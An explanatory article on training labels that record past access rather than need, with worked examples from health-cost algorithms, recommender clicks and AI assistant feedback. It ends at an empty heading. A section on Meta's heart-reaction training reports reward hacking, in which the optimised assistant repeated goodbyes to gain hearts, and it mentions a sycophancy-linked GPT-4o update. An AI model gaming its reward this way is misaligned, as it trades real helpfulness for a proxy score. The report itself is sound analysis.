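# Training Targets That Record Past Access Instead of Need

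## How a training target can record access instead of need

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples with recorded answers. Each recorded answer is a label, or training target, which the model learns to predict or, in some systems, to maximise. Designers usually care about something that no database holds directly, such as how ill a patient is or whether an answer helped the person who asked. If a label is recorded only after someone reaches a service, sees an option or chooses to respond, the labels partly measure past access. A model fitted to them will give higher scores to people who had more access than to people with the same need who had less.

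The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey records whether a doctor has ever diagnosed a participant with diabetes, and it also includes a blood test for the disease. A diagnosis requires a visit to a doctor, but the survey gave the blood test to everyone. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, trained a model to predict the diagnosis from age, body mass index and race or ethnicity, then compared its risk scores with a fuller label that also used the blood test. The scores were too low for every group, and the shortfall was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic participants. The researchers think unequal access to care may explain part of the difference between groups. Such a model can be perfectly calibrated for diagnoses (of the people it scores at 5%, 5% have a diagnosis) and still give the wrong risk of having diabetes.

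Need here means the quantity the designer wants the target to measure, such as illness, usefulness to a person, or a person's considered preference. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for one that is hard to observe, as a diagnosis stands in for a disease. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) write Y* for the quantity of interest and Y for its proxy. They point out that every predictive model for decision support assumes some relationship between the two, often without stating it. Held-out data cannot test that assumption because Y* is missing there too.

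Label bias is a mismatch between label and need that differs systematically between groups. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, give it a formal definition. For a group g,

P(Y* = Y | G = g) ≠ P(Y* = Y | G ≠ g),

so that the label agrees with the need more often inside the group than outside it, or less often. It follows that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone. A column of salaries is a correct label for income and may be a badly biased one for skill.

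Selection bias is error caused by differences between the cases with labels and the cases without them. The same missed appointment can lead to selection bias or label bias, depending on how the analyst handles the missing test result. Dropping everyone without a result and training on the rest risks selection bias, while keeping those people and entering "no disease" for them creates label bias wherever testing rates differ. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) report in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that this second practice is common in clinical machine learning. They use the term "disparate censorship" for the effect that occurs when clinicians test one group less than another at equal risk, which makes the less tested group's labels more biased.

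### The stages between a need and a label

A case has to pass four stages to become a label. The person must have access to the service, the service must show the person the relevant option, the person must respond, and the record must survive whatever filtering comes before training. The probability that a given case ends up with a recorded label is its propensity, and it is a product:

propensity = P(access) × P(shown, given access) × P(response, given shown) × P(kept, given response).

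In medicine, most of the loss can occur at the access stage. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) names underinsurance and the lack of reliable transport to a hospital among the barriers that lower spending on Black patients relative to equally sick White patients. Algorithms that predicted health costs therefore understated Black patients' needs. In recommender systems, exposure (whether a person saw the item or answer) matters more, because users can't click on a film that the site never showed them.

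For AI assistants, very few replies pass the response stage. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta that learns from "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The hearts are concentrated in a few kinds of use, including emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and users often give them to end a conversation warmly. A correct answer about a tax form may be just as useful but receive no heart.

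Filtering gets less attention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that a company buying preference judgments from a data vendor should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. A quality rule that rejects one group's way of writing or judging more often would distort the comparison between groups, whereas discarding records at random would not.

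### A zero with two meanings

The simplest model of all this has one line:

Y = Y* × T.

Y* is 1 if the person has the need or preference and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the case passes every stage and 0 if it fails at any of them. Y, the recorded signal, is 1 only when both are 1. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use this equation for people who copy an assistant's answer, where T marks whether the person is disposed to act on a preference at all. Their four combinations are these:

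| Preference Y* | Action T | Recorded copy Y | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The person liked the answer and copied it |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The person would have copied a good answer; this one was poor |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | The person liked the answer and did not copy it |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The person disliked the answer and would not have copied it anyway |

The target is 1 only when there is both a need and a record of it. A zero can mean "no need" or "no record", and the log does not show which. Some zeros are also more likely than others to hide a need, because people copy satisfying answers to factual questions into their notes but rarely copy lines from an open-ended chat, however much they enjoyed it. *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, 2019) earlier used the same product for recommender systems, where a click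 equals exposure times relevance.

The model assumes there are no false positives, which is an important simplification because people also click by accident or out of curiosity. It also fits implicit feedback, which designers infer from acts such as clicking or copying, better than explicit feedback, which people give through deliberate ratings or comparisons. A thumbs-down records a real negative, and a reply that nobody rated can stay blank in the data. An unrated reply becomes a false zero only if the pipeline records it as 0, as Meta's did when it labelled each reply 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart.

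Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 500 people in each group have the same need. Only people with the need respond, and filtering removes none of their responses.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the need | 500 | 500 |
| Of these, have access | 80% (400) | 20% (100) |
| Of these, see the option | 50% (200) | 50% (50) |
| Of these, respond | 10% (20) | 4% (2) |
| Labels | 20 | 2 |

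A model trained on the counts would estimate ten times as much need in A as in B. The gap combines a fourfold difference in access with a 2.5-fold difference in response, so a programme that raised B's access to 80% would bring its labels only to 8, still well short of A's 20. Collecting the same kind of data on ten times as many people would give 200 labels against 20, which would make the estimated ratio more precise but no less wrong. Dividing each count by its group's propensity, 0.04 in A and 0.004 in B, would return 500 in both. This is the idea behind inverse propensity weighting, but the log contains only the counts of 20 and 2, not the propensities.

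A label of zero is almost no evidence here that a person lacks the need. Of the 980 people in A without a label, 480 (49%) have the need, as do 498 of the 998 (49.9%) in B, compared with 50% of each group overall. Overall agreement between label and need is also a poor way to detect the problem, since it is 52.0% in A and 50.2% in B. The 500 people in each group who have no need are all correctly labeled zero, which obscures the difference between the groups among people who do have the need.

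This can happen even when no field in the data names the group, as long as the model's inputs let it tell the groups apart. In experiments reported in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025), researchers changed 25% of one group's positive training labels to negative in medical image datasets, then tested the resulting disease classifiers on clean labels. Where the images gave little clue to group membership, the mislabelled group lost little accuracy, because the model learned a single rule for everyone and the other group's labels were correct. The easier the groups were to separate, the more accuracy the mislabelled group lost.

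### When silence depends on the need itself

In the worked example, the chance that a person with the need leaves a label depends only on their group, and in B that chance is small. Statisticians call labels missing at random when, given the recorded facts X about a case, the chance of a label does not depend on the unseen value Y*: P(T = 1 | X, Y*) = P(T = 1 | X). If the chance still depends on Y* given X, the labels are missing not at random.

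Suppose the need in group B is an illness, severe in 250 people and mild in 250. The severely ill have more trouble reaching the clinic, so 10% of them have access, compared with 30% of the mildly ill. Average access is still 20% and B still yields two labels on average, but three quarters of its labels now come from mild cases. Even an analyst who knew the group's propensity of 0.004 would recover the right total of 500 but split it into 375 mild cases and 125 severe ones. If the data contain no other information about severity among the people who never came, the analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data. The true value is identifiable if the available data and stated assumptions determine it. Saito and colleagues use "missing not at random" somewhat more broadly, for click logs in which popular or frequently recommended items get clicks out of proportion to users' interest in them.

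### Noise and scarcity

Random label noise is a milder fault. If a clerk miscodes one record in ten regardless of whose it is, two groups with equal need will still show equal rates, and more data will make that equality clearer. Li and colleagues note that much of the research on unreliable labellers assumes roughly this kind of error, which excludes prejudices that many labellers share.

Having few examples of a group whose labels are correct is also a different problem, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) treats it separately from biased labels, whose causes in medicine include underdiagnosis and barriers to access. Obermeyer and colleagues illustrate scarcity with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. It aims at the right quantity and performs poorly in Black patients, probably because its developers calibrated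 it mainly on White ones. More data from Black patients, with accurate oxygen measurements, would help. (If someone later trains another model on the oximeter's readings, those readings become biased labels in their turn, which is how Li and colleagues classify the device.)

Collecting more data can do harm when the labels are biased. Li and colleagues took US census records in which about a third of men and a tenth of women earned over $50,000, and constructed a "true" target by relabelling some women as earning over $50,000 until the two rates matched. They then let a fairness-aware algorithm choose which people to label next, up to 200, using the recorded incomes. As data came in, the accuracy gap between men and women narrowed when measured against the recorded labels but widened when measured against the constructed target. The recorded labels also made men appear to be the disadvantaged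 group. Although the researchers invented the target in this test, they found the same pattern in real annotations of offensive tweets. There they deliberately used the most biased annotator available for each tweet, so the result shows that this can happen but gives little indication of how often.

The usual checks catch scarce data but miss a wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues report that cost-prediction algorithms predicted costs accurately for both Black and White patients. In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) describe this mechanism as harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. The Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, helps more than an accuracy score. The evaluator imagines a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and considers what would still be worrying. In the worked example,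 a model that predicted the labels perfectly would still score A ten times as high as B.

### How feedback steers an assistant

AI assistants learn partly from preference data, which record which answer a person judged better or whether the person approved of an answer. Lambert describes the basic procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow requests. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. For pairwise comparisons, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), where r is the score. Training adjusts r to make these probabilities match the recorded choices. Finally, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser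 makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This procedure is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers.

Users' voluntary reactions can enter at the second step. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The equation Y = Y* × T applies directly to such data, and any reward model that treats silence as disapproval will give lower scores to the kinds of answers that people appreciate but don't rate.

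In Meta's experiment with hearts, Han and colleagues gave the heart-predicting reward model a weight of 0.3 alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and hearts from live users rose by 28%. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which had supplied many of the hearts in the training data. People are also most likely to press the heart in these uses, so the live test has the same selection bias as the training data and cannot show whether the assistant became more useful to anyone else. The helpfulness score, which comes from a model of paid annotators' judgments, fell by 16%. Han and colleagues call the heart a practical proxy and do not claim to optimise true satisfaction.

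The same experiment produced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a feature that raises the score without improving the quality the score is meant to track. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly optimised version, which sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not left. Reward hacking can occur even when the designer has chosen the correct target, because the scorer only approximates that target, and it tends to increase with stronger optimisation. The access failure, by contrast, is already in the labels before optimisation starts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only in answers that also score high on helpfulness. This might well stop the goodbyes, but it would add no labels from the people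 and uses that seldom produce a heart.

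## Mathematical results: what incomplete labels can reveal

Suppose users copy 6% of an assistant's answers. Perhaps 60% of the answers satisfied the person who asked, and 10% of satisfied people copy. Or perhaps only 10% of the answers satisfied anyone, and 60% of satisfied people copy. In the notation of Y = Y* × T,

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × P(T = 1 | Y* = 1, X),

where X stands for everything recorded about the case. The log determines only the product on the left. Every satisfaction rate from 6% to 100% fits it when paired with a suitable copying rate, and a longer log measures the 6% more precisely without ruling out any of them.

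A more flexible model does not solve this problem. Wang and colleagues train two functions of the same prompt and answer, one for the chance that the person liked the answer and one for the chance that the person acts, so that the product of the two functions matches the recorded copies. Swapping the functions does not change the product, so the fit stays the same. The researchers' proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four combinations of preference and action equal the true ones.

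### Shared items and unknown scales

The same product arises in search engines, in a more favourable form. A click requires that the user notices a result and finds it relevant, and the chance of noticing depends largely on the result's position on the page, which many other results have also occupied. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Matters*, worked out when clicks determine relevance. Doubling every relevance and halving every chance of noticing would leave the data unchanged, so clicks can determine relevance at best up to a common scale. Clicks do so if and only if the positions form one connected network, where two positions are linked if the same item has appeared in both.

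*Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022) contains a small example in which the click probabilities are known exactly, so sampling error plays no part:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking 1 | A: 90% | B: 64% | C: 40% | D: 5% |
| Ranking 2 | B: 80% | A: 72% | D: 20% | C: 10% |

If everyone notices position 1, then A's relevance is 90%, B's is 80%, and users notice position 2 80% of the time. C must be twice as relevant as D. But A and B have appeared only in positions 1 and 2, and C and D only in positions 3 and 4, so C's relevance could be anything from 40% to 100%. The clicks are not enough to determine whether C belongs above A or below B, but showing A in position 3 to some users would settle it. Chen and colleagues also found disconnected networks in a real search dataset. According to *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025), similar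 items can sometimes replace identical ones, but the analyst has to assume that relevance changes continuously with the recorded features.

An unknown scale shared by all results doesn't affect their ranking, but unknown scales do matter when comparing groups of people. Moving a result is informative because its relevance stays the same wherever it appears. One group's needs have no such fixed relation to another's, so groups that differ in access or in readiness to respond each have their own unknown scale. In the earlier example, the 20 labels from group A and 2 from group B are consistent with equal need or with much greater need in B.

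### Two counts and three unknowns

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record dissatisfaction as well as satisfaction, which might seem to solve the problem. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, show why it does not. For a given topic, let q be the share of replies that satisfy the user, a the chance that a satisfied user rates the reply, and b the chance that a dissatisfied user does. If people rate honestly,

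share of replies with a thumbs-up = q × a,

share of replies with a thumbs-down = (1 − q) × b.

These are two equations in three unknowns. Suppose 10,000 replies receive 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down. Each row below reproduces those counts:

| Satisfied (q) | Satisfied users who rate (a) | Dissatisfied users who rate (b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 2% | 2% |
| 80% | 1% | 6% |

Splitting the traffic into more topics doesn't help, because each topic brings two more counts and three more unknowns.

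When q is 40%, satisfied and dissatisfied users rate equally often, so the labels are missing at random. An analyst can always find such a solution by setting a and b to the overall response rate. The same is true of data other than thumbs ratings. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) explains that every distribution of observed data has a representation in which the missing values are missing at random. Molenberghs and colleagues showed in 2008 that every missing-not-at-random model has a missing-at-random counterpart that fits the observed data equally well. Extra parametric assumptions can sometimes separate the two kinds of model, but the data cannot show whether those assumptions hold, as *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* (2021) notes. So no test on the labels can establish which kind of process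 produced them. *Formal and Informal Model Selection with Incomplete Data* (2008) instead recommends sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst repeats the estimate under a range of untestable assumptions and reports how much the result changes.

For the same reason, agreement between methods is weak evidence that their answer is right. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, explain that estimators which assume missingness at random, and add no restriction that conflicts with it, all approach the same answer as the amount of data grows, whether or not the assumption is true. An analyst who makes one estimate by weighting the ratings and another by imputing the missing ones will get about 40% both times, even if the truth is 80%.

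### Inverse propensity weighting, step by step

If the analyst knows how the labels went missing, or is willing to assume it, weighting can correct for the loss. The aim is to find the average of Y* over all N cases in the target population. Let e(X) = P(T = 1 | X) be the propensity of a case with recorded facts X. The estimator divides each recorded signal by its propensity and averages over everyone, including the people without labels:

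estimate = (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ / e(Xᵢ), where Yᵢ = Yᵢ* × Tᵢ.

1. Take one case with given X and Y*. Averaged over the chance that it gets a label, its term equals Y* × P(T = 1 | X, Y*) / e(X).
2. If the chance of a label does not depend on Y* once X is known, then P(T = 1 | X, Y*) = e(X). The two cancel, leaving Y*.
3. Averaging over all N cases gives (1/N) × Σ Yᵢ*, which is the target.

The cancellation requires labels to be missing at random given X, and it requires overlap, meaning that e(X) is above zero for every kind of case in the target population. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use the same argument for film ratings. They put a model's prediction error in place of Y* to estimate that error across all films, not just those people chose to rate. The estimator stays unbiased even if one person's decision to rate affects another's, but it requires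 the right propensities. A service that randomises what it shows knows them, while an analyst studying users' own choices has to estimate them.

If labels are not missing at random, the ratio P(T = 1 | X, Y*) / e(X) measures the error from weighting by e(X). Suppose 80% of users are satisfied, and 1% of satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 2% of all users. The ratio for satisfied users is then one half, and weighting by the overall response rate gives an estimate of 80% × ½ = 40% satisfied, the same as the uncorrected share among users who left a rating.

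This can easily happen in preference data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) stresses that the assumption concerns who scores the texts, not what the texts contain. If users' expertise affects both which answers they judge and which they prefer, and nobody recorded that expertise, weights calculated from the texts alone will be wrong.

Mathur and colleagues show that adjusting for an extra variable can introduce bias, which complicates the natural remedy of recording more about each case. Suppose long chats have two causes: difficult tasks, which leave people less satisfied, and talkative users, who rate more often. Even if difficulty and talkativeness are unrelated overall, they are related among long chats, because someone who talked at length about an easy task is probably talkative. Adjusting for chat length would therefore create a link between satisfaction and rating. Mathur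 and colleagues also show that if some set of recorded variables is adequate, then under fairly mild conditions it is enough to adjust for the fully recorded ones that causally affect either the quantity of interest or whether it is missing. In their analysis of changes in sexual identity in a Stockholm health survey, this rule excluded income. Including it pulled the estimated effects towards zero.

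### Groups with no labels and groups with few

Weighting cannot correct for a group whose propensity is zero, because that group has no labels to weight. Suppose a designer wants to know what share of a population needs a service, but 15% of the population cannot reach the place where needs are recorded. Weighting works perfectly for the other 85%, of whom 70% have the need. Dividing the weighted total by the whole population gives 0.85 × 70% = 59.5%, which is correct only if nobody in the missing group has the need. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives 70%, which is correct only if the missing group has the same rate of need as everyone else. The true share can be anywhere from 59.5% to 74.5%, with the upper limit reached if everyone in the missing group has the need.

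*A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections* (2026) points out that assuming values are missing at random does not help here, because there are no observed counterparts from which to fill them in. A model can extrapolate to the group from people who seem similar, but the answer depends on the modeller's judgment of similarity.

Small propensities satisfy the overlap condition but can make estimates vary widely. In the earlier example, people with the need had a propensity of 0.04 in group A and 0.004 in group B, so each label counts for 25 people in A and 250 in B. Both estimated totals average 500 over many repetitions, but the standard deviation is about 110 in A and 350 in B. In 13% of repetitions, B would produce no labels, and its estimated need would be zero.

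Effective sample size summarises this cost as the number of equally weighted labels that would give roughly the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

where wᵢ is the weight on label i. With 20 weights of 25 and 2 weights of 250, it is 1,000² / 137,500, or about 7. The analyst has 22 labels but the precision of 7. Schnabel and colleagues derive a bound on the estimator's error that grows with the squares of the inverse propensities, so uneven propensities can make the bound much larger even when the expected number of labels stays the same.

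One remedy is self-normalisation, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of N. It usually reduces the variance but introduces a small bias. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, combine it with a penalty on large weights during training, and use effective sample size as a diagnostic. When access is unequal, the largest weights belong to the people with the least access, so the penalty reduces the influence that the weighting was meant to restore to them.

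### Post-stratification and doubly robust estimation

Post-stratification estimates the satisfied share within each group, then averages these estimates, weighting each by the group's true share of the population. It uses the fact that P(Y* = 1) equals the sum over groups c of P(c) × P(Y* = 1 | c). If labels are missing at random within each group, the satisfied share among a group's labelled cases can estimate P(Y* = 1 | c).

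Suppose an assistant has 9,000 conversations about coding and 1,000 about relationships. Users rate 90 of the coding conversations, half of them positively, and 100 of the relationship conversations, 90 of them positively. The raw ratings are 71% positive (135 of 190). Post-stratification gives 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 90% = 54%. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its group's response rate gives the same result, because the 45 positive coding ratings each count for 100 conversations and the 90 positive relationship ratings each count for 10.

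The choice of shares determines whom the estimate represents. Morandi and Viswanathan use each topic's share of logged conversations, which corrects for users who stay silent but leaves out people who never use the assistant. Including those people requires population shares from another source and some labels from every group. Post-stratification also doesn't correct for differences in response within a group. If dissatisfied coders rate six times as often as satisfied ones, the 50% figure for coding is wrong even before weighting.

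Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a prediction model. The analyst first trains a model m(X) to predict Y* and fills in a prediction for every case. As Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, note, errors in that model pass straight into the final estimate if the analyst stops there. The remedy is to add a correction calculated from the labelled cases:

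estimate = (1/N) × Σ [ m(Xᵢ) + Tᵢ × (Yᵢ* − m(Xᵢ)) / ê(Xᵢ) ],

where ê(X) is the estimated propensity. Let μ(X) be the true average of Y* among cases with facts X. If labels are missing at random, the average error for those cases is

(μ(X) − m(X)) × (e(X)/ê(X) − 1).

The error is zero if either the prediction model or the propensity model is right. If both are slightly wrong, the error is the product of two small numbers. For example, a prediction 10 points too low and a propensity estimate that makes the weights 10% too large leave an error of one point. Frauen and colleagues apply the idea to rankings of language models. There, m can be an AI judge that predicts which answer a person would prefer, and human comparisons correct the judge's mistakes.

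Despite its name, the method can fail when dissatisfaction itself prompts people to rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 replies with 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, if the true satisfaction rate is 80%, a model trained on the ratings still predicts 40%. That is the share of ratings that are thumbs-up, so the correction averages zero and the estimate stays at 40%. Missingness at random is sufficient for these estimators to be valid but not necessary, and *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* describes a wider class of processes under which they remain valid. Each process in that class has a missing-at-random counterpart that generates identical data, so the labels do not show whether a given dataset belongs to that class.

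### Worst-case bounds

An analyst who is unwilling to assume anything about the people who stayed silent can still calculate a range. The econometrician Charles Manski pointed out in 1989 that the overall rate splits into two parts:

P(Y* = 1) = P(Y* = 1 | T = 1) × P(T = 1) + P(Y* = 1 | T = 0) × P(T = 0).

A survey or feedback log supplies everything on the right except P(Y* = 1 | T = 0), the rate among people who did not respond, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If 2% of users respond and 40% of them are satisfied, the lower bound is 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.8%, and the upper bound is 0.8% + 98% = 98.8%. The range is as wide as the share of people who did not respond, so collecting ten times as many ratings at the same response rate would not narrow it. The thumbs equations give the same limits, because a and b cannot exceed 100%.

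*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) applies this to a New York Times/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among respondents who chose one of the two main candidates, 54.4% supported Donald Trump. The conventional margin of sampling error is 2.5 points, or 2.8 after adjusting for survey design and weighting. With no assumption about the non-respondents, the estimate becomes 50.1% plus or minus 49.3 points. Weighting by age, race or education does not narrow this range, because the preferences of non-respondents within each category are also unknown.

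Assumptions about the people who didn't respond narrow the range. If Trump's support among non-respondents was between 30% and 70%, the margin of error would fall to 19.7 points. If it was between 0 and 10 points lower than among respondents, the estimate would be 49.5%, plus or minus 5.1 points. For the assistant with a 2% response rate, if between 40% and 90% of silent users are satisfied, then between 40% and 89% of all users are.

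The widest range shows how much of a precise estimate comes from assumptions about silent people, even if it has little practical use because nobody believes every silent voter supports the same candidate. Pollsters can later compare their assumptions with an election result, but people using a feedback log have no such check unless someone collects the data for one. The ranges also limit comparisons between groups. If two groups both respond at a rate of 2%, the ratings alone cannot show which is more satisfied.

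### Perfect calibration and more biased labels

A model that perfectly predicts the recorded label estimates the chance of a need multiplied by the chance that the need is recorded. In the example with groups A and B, half of each group has the need, but the correct scores for the label are 2% in A and 0.2% in B. The model is perfectly calibrated to the label, both overall and within each group, but a programme that accepted everyone with a score above 1% would take all of A and none of B.

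*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (Zhu, Ma and Li, 2023) describes an extreme case with film ratings. Horror lovers rate only horror films, romance lovers rate only romances, and everyone gives five stars. A model that predicts five stars for every film matches every observed rating, yet each group would give the other's favourite films a low score. Morandi and Viswanathan reach a similar conclusion using simulated feedback. Their model fitted the thumbs ratings well but missed the true satisfaction rate by 26 points.

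Li and colleagues found with census incomes and offensive tweets that more labels of the same kind can make the error worse. One of the five labelling strategies they tested, adaptive sampling, draws more cases from whichever group the model currently appears to serve less accurately. Biased labels can lead it to pick the wrong group, so the extra labels go to people who were already better served.

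In the census experiment, the misleading improvement also appeared in the rate at which the model correctly identified people with a positive target. After about 80 new labels, the gap in this rate between men and women had nearly closed on the recorded incomes, but it kept growing on the constructed target. This is probably because a model with few labels has learned little of any pattern, and each additional biased label brings it closer to the biased pattern.

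Comparing strategies on the recorded labels was also misleading. Uncertainty sampling, which requests labels for the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, appeared the fairest of the five strategies on recorded incomes but was the least fair on the constructed target. The tweet experiment produced a similar reversal. Li and colleagues recommend that practitioners examine how the labels arose before choosing an algorithm to collect more, since an algorithm designed for scarce data will treat a biased label as correct.

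### Information from outside the labels

The simplest way to resolve the ambiguity is to measure satisfaction directly. If 400 randomly chosen users all report whether an answer satisfied them, the margin of sampling error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 10% satisfaction from 60%. The survey also reveals the copying rate, which the analyst can use to interpret the rest of the log as long as users' copying habits stay the same. The sample must be random and nearly everyone must answer, because a survey with a 5% response rate has its own selection problem.

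Random exposure removes one factor from the product. If a service shows an item to a randomly chosen 5% of users, the exposure probability is 5% by design and does not depend on their preferences. Dividing by 0.05 then corrects for exposure among existing users. It does not correct for people who could not reach the service, or for those who saw the item, liked it and did not respond.

When several people can report the same event, the frequency of second reports depends on how readily people report. Under suitable assumptions, we can use that frequency to separate the reporting rate from the number of events.

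The remaining option is an assumption about response itself. *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) describes the common approach to data missing not at random: restrict the possible distributions and selection processes until only one answer fits the data. For thumbs, one extra number is enough. Let k = b/a be how many times more likely a dissatisfied user is to rate than a satisfied one, and let u and d be the shares of replies with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Dividing one thumbs equation by the other and solving for q gives

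q = k × u / (k × u + d).

With 80 thumbs-up and 120 thumbs-down, k = 1 gives 40% satisfaction, k = 1.5 gives 50%, and k = 6 gives 80%. Morandi and Viswanathan consider 1.5 to 6 the typical range for k and express this as a loose prior, a probability distribution over plausible values.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that an operator can centre the prior for k on the ratio of thumbs-down to thumbs-up on a dashboard, d/u, assuming that about half of users are satisfied. They argue that this is not circular because the prior is wide enough to absorb an error in that assumption. But substituting k = d/u into the formula gives q = 50% whatever the counts are, so the centre of the estimate repeats the assumption. An operator could avoid this by measuring k on conversations whose quality is already known, then applying that value to later versions of the assistant until users' rating habits change.

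## Audits against a direct measure: health spending and illness

An analyst who has a separate measure of need for the same people can check a label against it. Hospitals sometimes have the data for this check because they keep both patients' bills and their test results. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used both to audit a commercial algorithm that US health systems relied on to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million people a year.

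The extra care came from a "high-risk care management" programme, which gives patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The health system automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted costs for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

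### Equal costs and unequal illness

The audit covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The researchers took patients with the same score and compared their costs and their illness over the year that the score was meant to predict. If R is the score and H is a measure of health, a score that treats the groups alike satisfies

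E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White].

Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs, but the Black patients were sicker. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

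Both results are possible because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was $1,144 when the specific conditions were held constant. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally ill White patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer later described such cases as predicting A while hoping for B. Less of the spending on Black patients went to specialists and inpatient surgery, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit a pattern of late care. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes that insurance does not remove, such as transport problems, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' biases.

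Comparing selection rates would not have revealed the problem. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the algorithm might have appeared to favour them. On average, Black patients had 12% higher costs than White patients but 58% more active chronic conditions.

The researchers also expressed the gap in terms of places in the programme. In a simulation, they repeatedly replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm would probably not produce a share as high as 46.5%, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance, and never brought in a sicker White patient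 from below the cut-off.

### Diagnoses also depend on access

The audit counts chronic conditions from diagnosis codes, which patients receive only if they see a doctor, so its measure of illness could also be a record of access to care. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap in illness at a given score is even larger than the audit found. The problem is more serious for the proposed remedy, because a model trained to predict diagnosed conditions will still understate the needs of people whom doctors have not diagnosed.

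Obermeyer and colleagues also compared biomarkers, such as blood pressure and blood test results. At the same score, Black patients had more severe hypertension, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that these gaps imply mortality differences of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

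A laboratory result does not depend on whether a doctor records a diagnosis, but in routine care someone still has to order the test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they looked especially ill, the tested patients would be sicker than Black patients in general, and the measured biomarker gap would be too large. A biomarker can also relate to disease differently in different groups. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) explain that older equations estimated better kidney function for Black patients than for otherwise similar White patients with the same level of creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and that these estimates were largely accurate. Some of the creatinine gap may therefore not reflect a difference in kidney disease. Selective testing is less likely to explain the blood pressure gap, because clinics measure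 blood pressure routinely.

### Changing the label

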